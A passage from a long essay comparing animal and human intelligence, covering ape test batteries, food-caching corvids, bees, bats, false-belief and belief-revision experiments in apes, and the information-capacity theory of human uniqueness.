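All these comparisons assume that an ape's score reflects a lasting ability rather than its mood that day. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, tested this assumption at Leipzig Zoo. Every two weeks for about a year and a half, they gave five tasks to 43 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Some of the tasks resembled ones in the battery, such as finding food from the rattle of a shaken cup.

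Most of the results were stable across repeated tests. For each task, after allowing for measurement error, more than 75% of the differences between individuals came from lasting traits, and the rest came from temporary conditions such as how attentive an ape was that day. But some tests measured individuals poorly even when repeated. When the apes chose between five and seven pieces of food, their average score was steady but individual scores were unreliable. A task that required switching between rules gave such poor results that the team dropped it.

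Lasting differences need not be inborn. Apes that had spent more of their lives in research tended to do better. The best predictor of performance was the group an ape lived in, and the zoo's two chimpanzee groups differed in ways species could not explain. An average from one or two sites may therefore be stable but not typical of chimpanzees everywhere. Bohn and colleagues tested no children, so their work does not show how stable the gap between children and apes is.

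They also found that apes followed a person's gaze less and less at first, then settled at a low rate. The apes got no reward for looking up, and there was nothing on the ceiling to see. The chimpanzees' low score for gaze following in 2007 might likewise partly reflect a lack of interest rather than ability.

### Monkeys and bonobos

The battery soon became a standard tool. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have given all or part of it to ten more primate species, including gibbons and mouse lemurs, and to four parrot species. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends it to ravens. If the tests measure something like general intelligence, monkeys should do clearly worse on them than great apes, as they did in the experiments Deaner and colleagues collected.

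Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found much smaller differences than that. They tested 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on space and causality, and better than the baboons only on causality. The causality difference came mainly from the tool-use task, which no monkey solved, and it disappeared when the researchers left that task out. On theory of mind, the macaques scored higher than both species of ape.

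Some of the monkeys' scores are even higher than the children's scores from 2007. The macaques followed a person's gaze on 57% of trials, compared with 45% for the children. The baboons got 73% right on transposition, while the children got 57% and the chimpanzees 70%. The samples are small and the procedures differed a little, but the comparison shows that the names of the scales can be misleading. The macaques' higher score on gaze following does not mean that they understand other minds better than children do. Schmitt and colleagues point out that an animal can follow a gaze by reflex, and can choose the right cup in the intentions task because the person's hand was near it. The children's higher scores on the same tasks do not prove that they were thinking about minds either, though other evidence suggests that children do.

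The lack of a clear gap between monkeys and apes may also reflect the battery's design more than the animals' abilities. Many of its social tasks come from research on how children develop specifically human skills. These tasks may be too hard to separate monkeys from apes, while some of the physical tasks may be too easy. If so, the battery is better at showing what children can do that other primates cannot than at ranking the other primates. Barton and Barrett criticise this bias towards human abilities. Because of it, the chimpanzees' equal physical scores are stronger evidence of ability than their low social scores are of inability.

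Even humans' two closest relatives do not fall neatly into order, because each, like the invented minds A and B, is ahead on one ability and behind on another. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, report that bonobos did better on tasks that involve theory of mind, and chimpanzees on tasks that involve tools and physical causality. The difference matches how they live, since bonobos are more tolerant of one another and chimpanzees depend more on tools to get food. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* says the difference may come from attention and motivation more than from ability, and notes that some bonobos have equalled or beaten chimpanzees at using tools in the laboratory.

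## Specialized abilities in corvids, food-caching birds, bees and bats

Bonobos and chimpanzees each do better at the tasks that matter more in their own way of life. According to the adapted intelligence hypothesis, this pattern is normal because natural selection shapes mental abilities much as it shapes beaks and wings, making each species good at the problems its survival depends on. Sherry (1999) makes this case for memory in *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds*. Learning and memory also have disadvantages, as *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* points out, so one would expect them to improve only where the benefit is greater.

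The hypothesis predicts that a species will be unusually good at some tasks but not others. A bird that lives on food it has hidden should be unusually good at remembering places but has no special need to remember colours. Two species might therefore rank differently on tests of place and colour memory, whereas a species with greater general intelligence should do better on both. Deaner and colleagues found no such specialization, but they compared only primates, whose ways of life differ far less than those of a crow, a honeybee and a bat.

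### Birds that store food

In a good year, a Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crows, buries 22,000 to 33,000 pine seeds in more than 7,000 places. It lives on them through the mountain winter and feeds them to its young. Pinyon jays also depend heavily on stored seeds, while western scrub-jays and Mexican jays depend on them much less. In *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, Balda and Kamil therefore predicted that nutcrackers and pinyon jays would remember places better than the other two species.

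Researchers let birds hide seeds in sand-filled cups in the floor of a room, then swept away all signs of digging. When the birds returned a week later to search, nutcrackers and pinyon jays were more accurate than scrub-jays, whether they had been given 90 cups to choose from or only 15. Having only 15 cups left the birds little room to choose convenient hiding places. In a longer experiment, each seed was in one of six neighbouring cups, so a guessing bird would make 2.5 errors on average before finding it. All four species tested made fewer errors than that even after 250 days, and nutcrackers and pinyon jays made the fewest overall.

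To test whether the better birds were cleverer in general or more at ease in a laboratory, researchers gave all four species a memory test on a computer screen. A bird pecked a red or green spot, went to the back of the chamber to peck a key, and then had to choose the colour it had not just seen. The delay before the choice grew by 0.1 seconds after each correct answer and shrank by 0.2 seconds after each mistake, so it would level off where the bird was right two-thirds of the time. The species did not differ significantly. The same birds then did the task with positions instead of colours, and the nutcrackers were far better than all three jays.

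Balda and Kamil argue that a difference in general intelligence would have produced the same order in both tests. Other results fit their hypothesis less well. Pinyon jays had equalled nutcrackers at finding seeds, but did no better than the other jays at remembering positions on the screen. Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species*, found that scrub-jays and pinyon jays both beat nutcrackers in a maze that tested memory for changing locations. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, report that pinyon jays also beat nutcrackers at reversal learning with both colours and places, and link this to the jays' life in flocks of up to 500. A researcher who can invoke either food storing or group living could explain almost any order of the four species after seeing it, so the result that Balda and Kamil predicted is the most convincing.

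In the tit family, which species ranks highest depends on the ability being compared. Most tits store large amounts of food in autumn, and Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, describes them as specialists in spatial memory. The more a species specialises in storing, the larger its hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering places. Great tits do not store food, but they are inventive and good at learning by watching others, and have a reputation as the "smartest among tits". However, *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* notes that early studies did not always find better spatial memory in storing species.

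### What the birds remember

A bird that stores perishable food needs to know how old the food is as well as where it is. *Time in mind* describes an experiment on this that Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998. Scrub-jays hid wax worms and peanuts, and some of them had learned from experience that worms go bad. When these jays came back after 4 hours, they searched mainly for worms. After 124 hours they avoided the worms and searched for peanuts. Jays that had only found fresh worms looked for worms both times. The experimenters had removed all the food before the birds searched, so smell could not have guided them.

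Researchers call this episodic-like memory because, like people's memories of events in their own lives, it includes what happened, where and when. Jays can also remember which other bird was watching when they hid food, according to *Why might animals remember?*, and they change their expectations if a food decays at an unexpected rate. None of this shows that a jay relives the moment when it hid a worm. In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) consider it unclear whether the birds rely on simple associations or on something like mental time travel.

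Apes have no clear lead over jays in remembering what happened, where and when. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that chimpanzees found rewards by associating them with locations rather than by using this kind of memory. This one failure does not show that jays outperform chimpanzees, and *Thinking chickens* cites other studies as evidence of episodic memory in great apes.

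Recordings from black-capped chickadees, small North American tits, partly show how a bird's brain stores a hiding place. In a 2024 study by Chettih and colleagues, the birds hid sunflower seeds in a grid of identical compartments, each behind a rubber flap. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* describes the finding that, for each seed a bird hid, neurons in its hippocampus fired in a sparse pattern, like a barcode for that event. A very similar pattern returned when the bird retrieved the seed.

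Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, point out that the barcode seems to return only once the bird has begun to retrieve the seed. This fits cued recall, in which something in front of the bird brings the memory back, better than free recall, in which the bird remembers the place from elsewhere. A chickadee may therefore recognize a hiding place on arrival without being able to recall it beforehand. Nutcrackers may need to remember places from a distance, because they can store food up to 32 km from their home range and would waste energy flying around until somewhere looked familiar. *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* suggests this, but so far it is only an expectation.

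### Ravens on tests designed for apes

Ravens also store food, but they do well at tasks that have little to do with storing it. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave 25 birds of three species ten trials each on the transparent-tube task from MacLean's self-control study. The table combines their results with those of MacLean and colleagues for mammals.

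| Species | Correct (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97.0 | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95.0 | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95.0 | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0 | 89.0 |

These scores show that an animal can control an impulse to reach for food without a large brain. Ravens and chimpanzees may still differ in self-control, because a task on which both score 100% is too easy to reveal a difference. Success also depends on the equipment. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that domestic cats could match the apes and crows, but did worse when the tube was smaller. Experience with transparent objects also helps, and all of Kabadayi and colleagues' birds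 had encountered them from a young age.

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens can plan ahead. Ravens learned to open a box of food with a stone, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. Later, in a different place, each raven chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. It could use its choice only when the box or the person appeared 15 minutes later. Kabadayi and Osvath report that the ravens picked the bottle cap 143 times out of 144, and picked and used the stone in 79% of trials. With a delay of 17 hours, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the cap. A raven choosing at random would have picked the right object 25% of the time. When the tray also held a small treat, the ravens left it and took the useful object in nearly three-quarters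 of trials.

An animal could do all this without thinking about the future, as Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argues. In Lind's model, an object that leads to food gains value of its own:

new value = old value + α × (value of the food − old value)

Suppose the food is worth 1, the cap's value starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The ravens traded the cap 35 times in training, which would raise its value to 1 − 0.9³⁵, or about 0.97. They had also learned that the other objects brought nothing. A raven that always took the most valuable object would choose the cap, however long it had to wait to use it. Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in the ravens' results and in an earlier study of bonobos and orangutans.

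Kabadayi and Osvath reply to explanations of this kind that if only the object's value mattered, the delay should have made no difference. When the ravens could use the object almost at once, they always chose it over the treat, but when they had to wait, they chose it nearly three-quarters of the time. However, they did the version without a wait last, after many more rewarded trials, so the object might have gained value in the meantime. It is therefore uncertain whether the ravens planned. But Lind's explanation applies equally to the apes, so it gives no reason to rank apes above ravens.

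Eight hand-raised ravens took 15 of the 16 tasks in the Primate Cognition Test Battery, all except the one that uses a stick, at four ages between 4 and 16 months. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities and theory of mind, slightly worse on causality and communication, and worse on space. The ravens scored about as well at four months as at 16. The evidence that the gap between ravens and apes varied by skill was borderline (p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05).

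Ravens' low score on space does not fit well with the adapted intelligence hypothesis, because ravens hide food and have to find it again. One explanation is that hidden food stays where it is, while many of the battery's spatial tasks involve following food as a person moves cups around. Another is that the ravens saw the experimenter as a rival for the food. Scores may also depend on how well the birds know the experimenter. The ravens were tested by people who had raised them by hand, whereas parrots of four species, tested by people who had not, scored no better than chance on any scale.

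### Bees and bats

Honeybees have fewer than a million neurons, yet they can tell one another where to find food. A forager that has found good flowers returns to the hive and runs across the vertical comb while waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. Karl von Frisch worked out the code in the 1940s. The run's angle from vertical matches the food's angle from the sun, and a longer run means the food is further away. In 2005 Riley and colleagues used radar to track bees that had followed a dance. When they caught some of these bees leaving the hive and released them elsewhere, the bees flew the course that would have led from the hive to the food.

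The evidence that bees understand numbers is less secure. In 2018, Howard and colleagues trained honeybees to choose the picture with fewer shapes from pairs of pictures showing one to four shapes each. When the bees then had to choose between a blank picture and one with shapes, they tended to choose the blank, as if they understood that zero is less than one. MaBouDi and colleagues later found that bees may solve such tasks by using visual cues that change with number, such as how busy a picture looks. Since a blank picture is the least busy, the bees might have chosen it without any concept of zero.

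Most bats find their way in the dark by calling and listening for the echoes. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so the echo from a moth one metre away returns in about six milliseconds, and the bat can judge the moth's distance from the delay. In 2024 Goldshtein and colleagues moved wild Kuhl's pipistrelles, a small insect-eating species, away from their roosts. The bats could work out where they were and fly several kilometres home by echolocation alone. This requires memory as well as good hearing, which is a reason to count it as intelligence.

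Egyptian fruit bats rely more on sight. Toledo and colleagues (2020) tracked 172 wild ones over four years in an area where they had also mapped the fruit trees. The bats made long, straight flights to particular trees, often took shortcuts and rarely searched at random, as they would if they had a map of the area in memory. A shortcut is good evidence of a map only if the bat has never flown that route before. Harten and colleagues therefore tracked young bats from their first flights outdoors and found that some of their shortcuts were new.

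### How small brains do it

A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's, but brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Chappell describes a 2016 study by Olkowicz and colleagues, which found that parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. The birds' neurons are smaller and more tightly packed, perhaps because a flying animal has to keep its weight down.

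Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* compares the number of neurons in the pallium, the counterpart of the mammalian cortex, with the number in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The ratio is 0.26 in mammals, 0.98 in songbirds and 1.6 in parrots. Among birds, species with more neurons in the pallium invent new behaviours more often, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. The bird pallium lacks the layers of a mammal's cortex, but *NSF Workshop Report* describes similarities in how their circuits are organised.

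Ravens have densely packed neurons, but a chimpanzee still has some twelve times as many neurons as a raven if primate neurons are about equally dense in small and large brains. Either the tests do not require most of the chimpanzee's neurons, or the raven uses its own more efficiently. Honeybees perform the waggle dance with far fewer neurons, so even a complicated skill may need few if it deals with only one kind of problem.

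### Distant relatives with similar abilities

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, so similar abilities in crows and apes probably evolved independently. These abilities do not fit a ranking of animals by how closely they are related to humans. Bastos and Taylor give the example of a test in which a person carries food inside a container and leaves the food behind one of several screens. An animal has to work out where the food is without seeing it move. Great apes, crows and parrots can do this, but lemurs, which are primates, fail.

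These results also count against Macphail's hypothesis that unfair tests explain the apparent differences in intelligence between non-human vertebrates. If it were correct, crows and apes should differ more than lemurs and apes do, because fair tests should be harder to design for more distantly related animals. Instead, lemurs differ more from apes than crows do. The single-scale view could still be right, since crows, parrots and apes could all be near the top of one scale and lemurs lower down.

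### Whether the skills transfer

A defender of ranking can reply that a skill for one purpose should not count for much. On this view, intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of problem, including new ones, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. An animal that excelled at one task would then rank below an animal that was fairly good at everything. One way to assess this reply is to check whether birds, bees and bats can apply their skills to problems other than those for which the skills probably evolved.

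The waggle dance does badly on this test because bees use it only to indicate the locations of nectar, pollen, water and new nest sites, and it can't indicate every location. Von Frisch put food at the top of a radio mast above a hive. The bees that found it danced, but the others searched the ground nearby because the dance has no signal for height.

Nutcrackers also use their memory for places in tasks other than finding caches. In one experiment by Balda and Kamil's group, birds emptied four holes, left the room for five minutes and came back to find those four and four new ones open. To do well, they had to avoid the holes they had already visited, the reverse of returning to a cache. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays learned this faster than scrub-jays and Mexican jays. Nutcrackers were also best at remembering positions on a screen, but not colours, so their skill seems to cover places in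 general and little else. Fruit bats use their mental maps to find new routes, which shows flexibility in navigation but is not evidence of flexibility on other problems.

Some animals can apply a more abstract rule to new cases. In Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012), *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees*, chickadees learned to judge whether the notes in a sequence were all the same or different. They could apply the rule to new notes within the pitch range used in training, but had only limited success outside it. Honeybees can learn to match a colour to a sample, according to *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure*. In the best-known experiment (Giurfa and colleagues, 2001), bees that had learned to match colours could then match striped patterns, and bees trained with smells could match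 colours. Bumblebees can learn a two-step puzzle from others. Judging bees by the dance alone would therefore underestimate how widely they can learn.

Kea, which are New Zealand parrots, provide some of the best evidence of broad intelligence in birds. Bastos and Taylor describe experiments in which a person took a hidden token from each of two jars and the kea chose between the two hands. Only some tokens earned food. The kea preferred the jar with the higher proportion of rewarding tokens, not just the one with fewer unrewarding tokens. They also took into account whether a barrier blocked the lower part of each jar and whether the person had shown a preference for rewarding tokens. A single-purpose skill would not let them combine proportions with information about objects and people. The ravens' success with both stones and bottle caps is weaker evidence of breadth, because general rules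 of association could explain it.

The defence of ranking is therefore partly right. Corvids and parrots appear to have more than one specialized ability, and that breadth is a reason to rank a kea above an animal that can only navigate. But measuring breadth requires judgement, as choosing weights for a composite score does. Someone has to decide which problems count as different and how much help an animal may have with each. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reports that pigeons can transfer a matching rule to new pictures as well as monkeys do, but only if they train with three pictures instead of two and have to peck the sample 20 times. A researcher who gave both animals the monkeys' training would conclude that pigeons had narrower abilities.

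## Whether human and animal minds differ in degree or in kind

Pigeons and monkeys seem to differ in degree when learning a matching rule, since both have the ability and monkeys have more of it. Many people think humans differ from other animals in kind, meaning that humans have a capacity other animals lack, and that no amount of what a chimpanzee has would add up to a human mind. A bat that navigates by echoes, for example, differs in kind from a sparrow, which has no such sense.

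Some differences between minds are differences in both degree and kind. *Uniquely human cognition*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of the sequence ABAB. An animal must remember at least four items to notice that AB has repeated, so an animal that can remember only three will never notice, however often it sees the sequence. Being able to remember one more item creates a new ability. Showing that humans can do something no ape can do therefore does not rule out that a difference in one shared quantity, such as memory capacity, explains it.

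If humans have more of the same abilities that apes have, premise 1 (that one scale ranks all minds) can be true, provided that those abilities rise and fall together. If humans have a capacity that apes lack, premise 2 (that humans rank above apes) is easy to defend for that capacity. But premise 1 becomes harder to defend, because other animals may also have capacities that humans lack. Bats have echolocation and humans have grammar, for example, and there is no common unit for comparing amounts of the two.

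The single-scale view works best if there is a threshold between apes and humans. One scale could then both rank humans above apes and explain why humans can do things that apes can't do at all. But distance on the scale would be a poor guide to differences in ability, because a small increase that crosses the threshold could matter more than a large one elsewhere. It would also be unclear whether there are more thresholds above humans, though the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the step to humans cannot be repeated.

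### Darwin's case for degree

In *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, a chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin called the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He was defending his theory of evolution, since it would be hard to believe that human mental powers had evolved gradually if they were wholly unlike those of other animals. He argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is wider than the gap between an ape and a human, and that countless intermediate animals fill that wider gap.

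Darwin then looked for traces of each human faculty in animals. As evidence of attention, he described a man who bought monkeys from the Zoological Society and trained them to perform. The man offered to pay double if he could first keep a few for several days, because he could quickly tell which ones paid attention and would be worth training. As evidence of memory, Darwin reported that his dog obeyed him at once after five years apart.

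Much of Darwin's evidence is anecdote. He also tried to fill the interval between apes and Newton with a ranking of human peoples, which nobody should accept today. His argument about the lamprey is better, but it shows only that evolution can cross a large gap in small steps. New capacities can appear along the way, and they can make animals differ in kind from their ancestors, as animals with eyes differ from the eyeless animals they descended from.

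### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, accept gradual evolution but think Darwin was wrong that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They agree that animals are good at relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but argue that only humans reason about relations between relations. Young children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. They think this ability also makes language, causal explanation and the understanding of other minds possible.

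The usual test is relational match-to-sample. The animal sees a sample pair, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. BB is correct because, like AA, it consists of two identical items, even though the pairs share no item. If the sample is EF, the correct choice is GH, not JJ. Chimpanzees, three orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test with pairs, and baboons and pigeons with larger sets.

Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one that matches. One measure of variety is Shannon entropy. A display of identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits, one of 16 different icons has log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and one of two different icons has 1 bit. In 2001 Fagot and colleagues taught the task to two baboons and two people with sets of 16 icons, then cut the samples to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still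 did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. This would be expected if the baboons were judging variety, because a display with 1 bit of entropy is harder to tell from one with 0 bits than a display with 4 bits is.

The result is better evidence of how those two baboons solved the task than of how apes do, which can pass with only two icons. Penn and colleagues think apes may just be more sensitive to variety. They also point out that animals are poor at transferring the idea of sameness from one task to another. Another group of baboons learned to judge whether objects looked the same, and learned separately to sort objects into food and non-food. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they could reliably judge whether two new objects belonged to the same category.

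The best evidence of analogy in an animal comes from Sarah, a chimpanzee who communicated with plastic tokens. In 1981 researchers reported that she judged a padlock and key to be related in the same way as a tin can and can opener. She also seemed to solve analogies between geometric shapes, but later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, which a person would not do. By 2008 nobody had repeated her success with household objects, so it was weak evidence that apes can reason by analogy, but still a reason not to rule it out.

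David Premack, the psychologist who trained Sarah, defended a difference in kind on other grounds in 2007, arguing that an animal's skill usually serves one goal while the human counterpart serves any number of them. A cat that brings live mice to her kittens teaches them only to hunt, whereas people teach one another everything from table manners to algebra. But breadth is a matter of degree, and the kea that combined proportions with information about barriers and people were using their skills fairly broadly.

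Several psychologists disputed the conclusions of *Darwin's mistake* in the same journal. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought Penn and colleagues might be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. Thomas Suddendorf, in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), called it premature to reduce the difference to one trait. He thinks human and animal minds appear discontinuous because the hominids most closely related to us are extinct. If Neanderthals and earlier human species were still alive, researchers might find a series of minds between chimpanzees and people. This would remove a reason to think that the gap arose in a single evolutionary leap, although the gap between the species alive today would be just as large.

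Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, found the evidence about animals convincing but asked whether external symbol systems, rather than a new kind of brain process, produced the difference between human and animal minds. If so, humans without language or other symbols might reason much more like apes. A typical adult human would still differ in kind from a typical ape, but part of the cause would lie outside the individual mind.

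### False beliefs, evidence and pretence

Penn and colleagues also argued that only humans think about causes that nobody can observe, such as other people's mental states. A standard test is whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues adapted a version made for infants, which requires no speech. They tracked the eyes of about 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watching short films.

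Projeto GAP's *Humans aren't the only great apes that can 'read minds'* describes how researchers held apes' interest by filming quarrels that involved a colleague in an ape costume. In one film, a man sees the costumed figure hide in a haystack. The man goes away, the figure leaves, and the man comes back to look for it. The apes knew the haystack was empty, but they tended to look towards it before the man acted, as if they expected him to search there. A second experiment, in which the figure hid an object in a box, had similar results.

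An ape could expect a person to look for a moved object in its old place without having any idea of belief, if it had learned that people search where they last saw something. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano et al., 2019) tested this explanation. Some apes first learned that a new kind of barrier was opaque, while others learned that a barrier that looked the same from a distance was see-through. All of them then watched a film in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque expected him to search in the old place. The man behaved identically in both cases, so a rule about his visible behaviour can't easily explain the difference. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see.

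That is good evidence against the claim that apes respond only to what they can observe, but it does not show that they understand beliefs as well as adult humans do. The apes only had to watch a film, and Krupenye and colleagues claim an understanding "at least on an implicit level". An ape that looks at the right haystack might be unable to use the same knowledge to plan a deception or explain a mistake.

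Another supposed mark of human reason is the ability to change one's mind for good reasons. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), tested this ability at a sanctuary in Uganda by giving chimpanzees conflicting clues about which box held food. The rattle of a shaken box was a weak clue, and a direct view of the food was a strong one. The researchers ran five experiments, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to GS Times' *Study Shows Chimpanzees Can Revise Beliefs Using Evidence*.

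The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with a Bayesian model, which multiplies the odds by the strength of each clue. If a rattle makes the left box three times as likely as the right one, and a view of food makes the right box 20 times as likely as the left, the combined odds are 3 to 20, so there is a 20/23, or 87%, chance that the food is in the right box. A chimpanzee that heard the rattle first should therefore switch to the right box when it sees the food, while one that saw the food first should stay with the right box when it hears the rattle. The chimpanzees followed this pattern, changing their choice when the new evidence was stronger and keeping it when it was weaker.

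Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees represented the evidence explicitly and reflected on it. Following the better clue would produce the same basic pattern, so this conclusion depends on how well the model predicts their choices across all five experiments. Even if the chimpanzees only followed the better clue, they did more than stick with their first choice or follow the latest clue. Their disadvantage compared with people is more likely to be in how many pieces and kinds of evidence they can combine.

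The evidence about imagination comes from a single animal, Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with lexigrams (symbols on a keyboard). *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) adapted pretend tea parties that psychologists had used with children in the 1980s. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to pour one cup back. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi usually pointed to the cup that would still have held juice. In another experiment he could tell real juice from pretend juice, so he probably did not think the cup was really full.

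When the researchers repeated the first test with an imaginary grape, Kanzi was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, as Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* reports. He followed a game that people had started and was not shown to invent one himself, whereas two-year-olds routinely do. He cannot be tested again because he died in March 2025 at the age of 44, according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026). Apes without his unusual upbringing may lack this ability, or may need a different test to show it.

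These experiments make it hard to maintain that apes cannot understand mistaken beliefs, weigh evidence or imagine things. They are weaker evidence against the claim that apes cannot reason by analogy. Weighing two clues about one piece of food does not require an ape to see that a bird is related to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

### Information capacity as a single cause

If apes manage simple versions of many human skills, a single limit might hold them back in all of them. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose that this limit is how much information a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning in a given time. They argue that humans evolved a larger capacity, mainly through more densely packed neurons in the cortex, and that no special module for language, tools or social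 life is needed to explain human uniqueness.

Their theory gives a different explanation of the failures that Penn and colleagues describe. Comparing a bird and its nest with a dog and its doghouse requires keeping four things in mind at once. A mind with room for only two or three can learn each relation but can't compare them. Children under five often fail such tasks too, and both children and chimpanzees do better when someone gives them a symbol for "same", because a symbol represents a relation as one item and leaves room for other items.

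Cantlon and Piantadosi predict that species will also differ on simple tasks, where no special human skill should help. In oddity learning, an animal finds food by tipping over whichever of three objects differs from the other two. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took an average of 203, and six-year-olds took 96. Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800 trials.

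A computer model shows how more memory could produce a new ability. The model searches for a short program that generates a sequence. For "abbabbabb", it could find "repeat abb three times", which is shorter than listing all nine letters and also predicts how the sequence continues. For very short sequences, no program is shorter than the list, so even a perfect learner can only memorise them. The model began to find patterns once its memory could hold more than four or five items. A small increase in memory could therefore turn an animal that memorises into one that discovers rules.

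Information capacity offers the most serious modern case for a single dimension. Unlike the general factor G, which may be only a summary of test scores, information capacity, if it exists, is a property of the brain that produces good performance on many tests. It would place humans above apes, as premise 2 requires, and explain differences in kind in a way consistent with premise 1. It could also explain why crows, which have densely packed neurons, do as well as many primates.

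### Objections to the capacity theory

Nobody has yet measured this capacity in humans and apes on a common scale. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that it is difficult to measure directly, and that it may differ between social and physical problems or between simple and complex vision. If it does, measuring it would again produce an ability profile. They also say that species' specialized functions rule out a "unitary definition of intelligence across species". Their claim that the human advantage over other primates has one main cause is narrower than premise 1, and it could be true even if a bat's echolocation had no place on the scale.

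The evidence for a threshold at about four items is mixed. Read and colleagues' estimate of 2±1 items would put chimpanzees below it, but Kofi's searches and Ayumu's recall of numerals suggest that some chimpanzees can remember more than four. Remembering places may be easier than relating four things to one another, but then the threshold would have to be defined by something other than the number of items in memory. It is also unclear at what age children would cross the threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite research that dates reasoning about four-way relations to age 11, but they place the change to four-item rules between ages three and five.

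The model's threshold also depends on which operations its programmers built in. With a ready-made instruction for "abb", it could describe some sequences more briefly and find a pattern sooner. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

Cantlon and Piantadosi find further support in a theorem about computers. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed memory could recognise. It cannot, for example, check whether any number of a's is followed by an equal number of b's, because it would have to keep an ever-larger count. This is a real threshold in how memory grows, but human and chimpanzee brains are on the same side of it because both have a fixed limit. A person with an endless supply of paper would be on the other side,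 which fits Lupyan's explanation better than one based on a larger brain.

Language may also account for much of the difference in learning speed. Psychologists often test whether an animal that has learned to choose A over B and B over C will choose A over C. According to *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, pigeons take about 1,600 trials to behave as if they understood this kind of inference. People take about 800 with the same training, but only one or two if someone states the relations. An explanation therefore increases the human advantage over pigeons from about twofold to about a thousandfold. Capacity might be what allows people to learn a language, but the trial counts alone can't show that.

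The prediction that animals will have some success on every supposedly human task is also easy to satisfy, because an ape's success counts as evidence of continuity and its failure can be explained by saying the task needed more capacity than the ape has. The experiments on false beliefs, evidence and pretence fit the theory, but they would fit almost any theory on which apes share some human abilities. A stricter test would estimate an ape's capacity from one set of tasks and use that estimate to predict where the ape will fail on another set.

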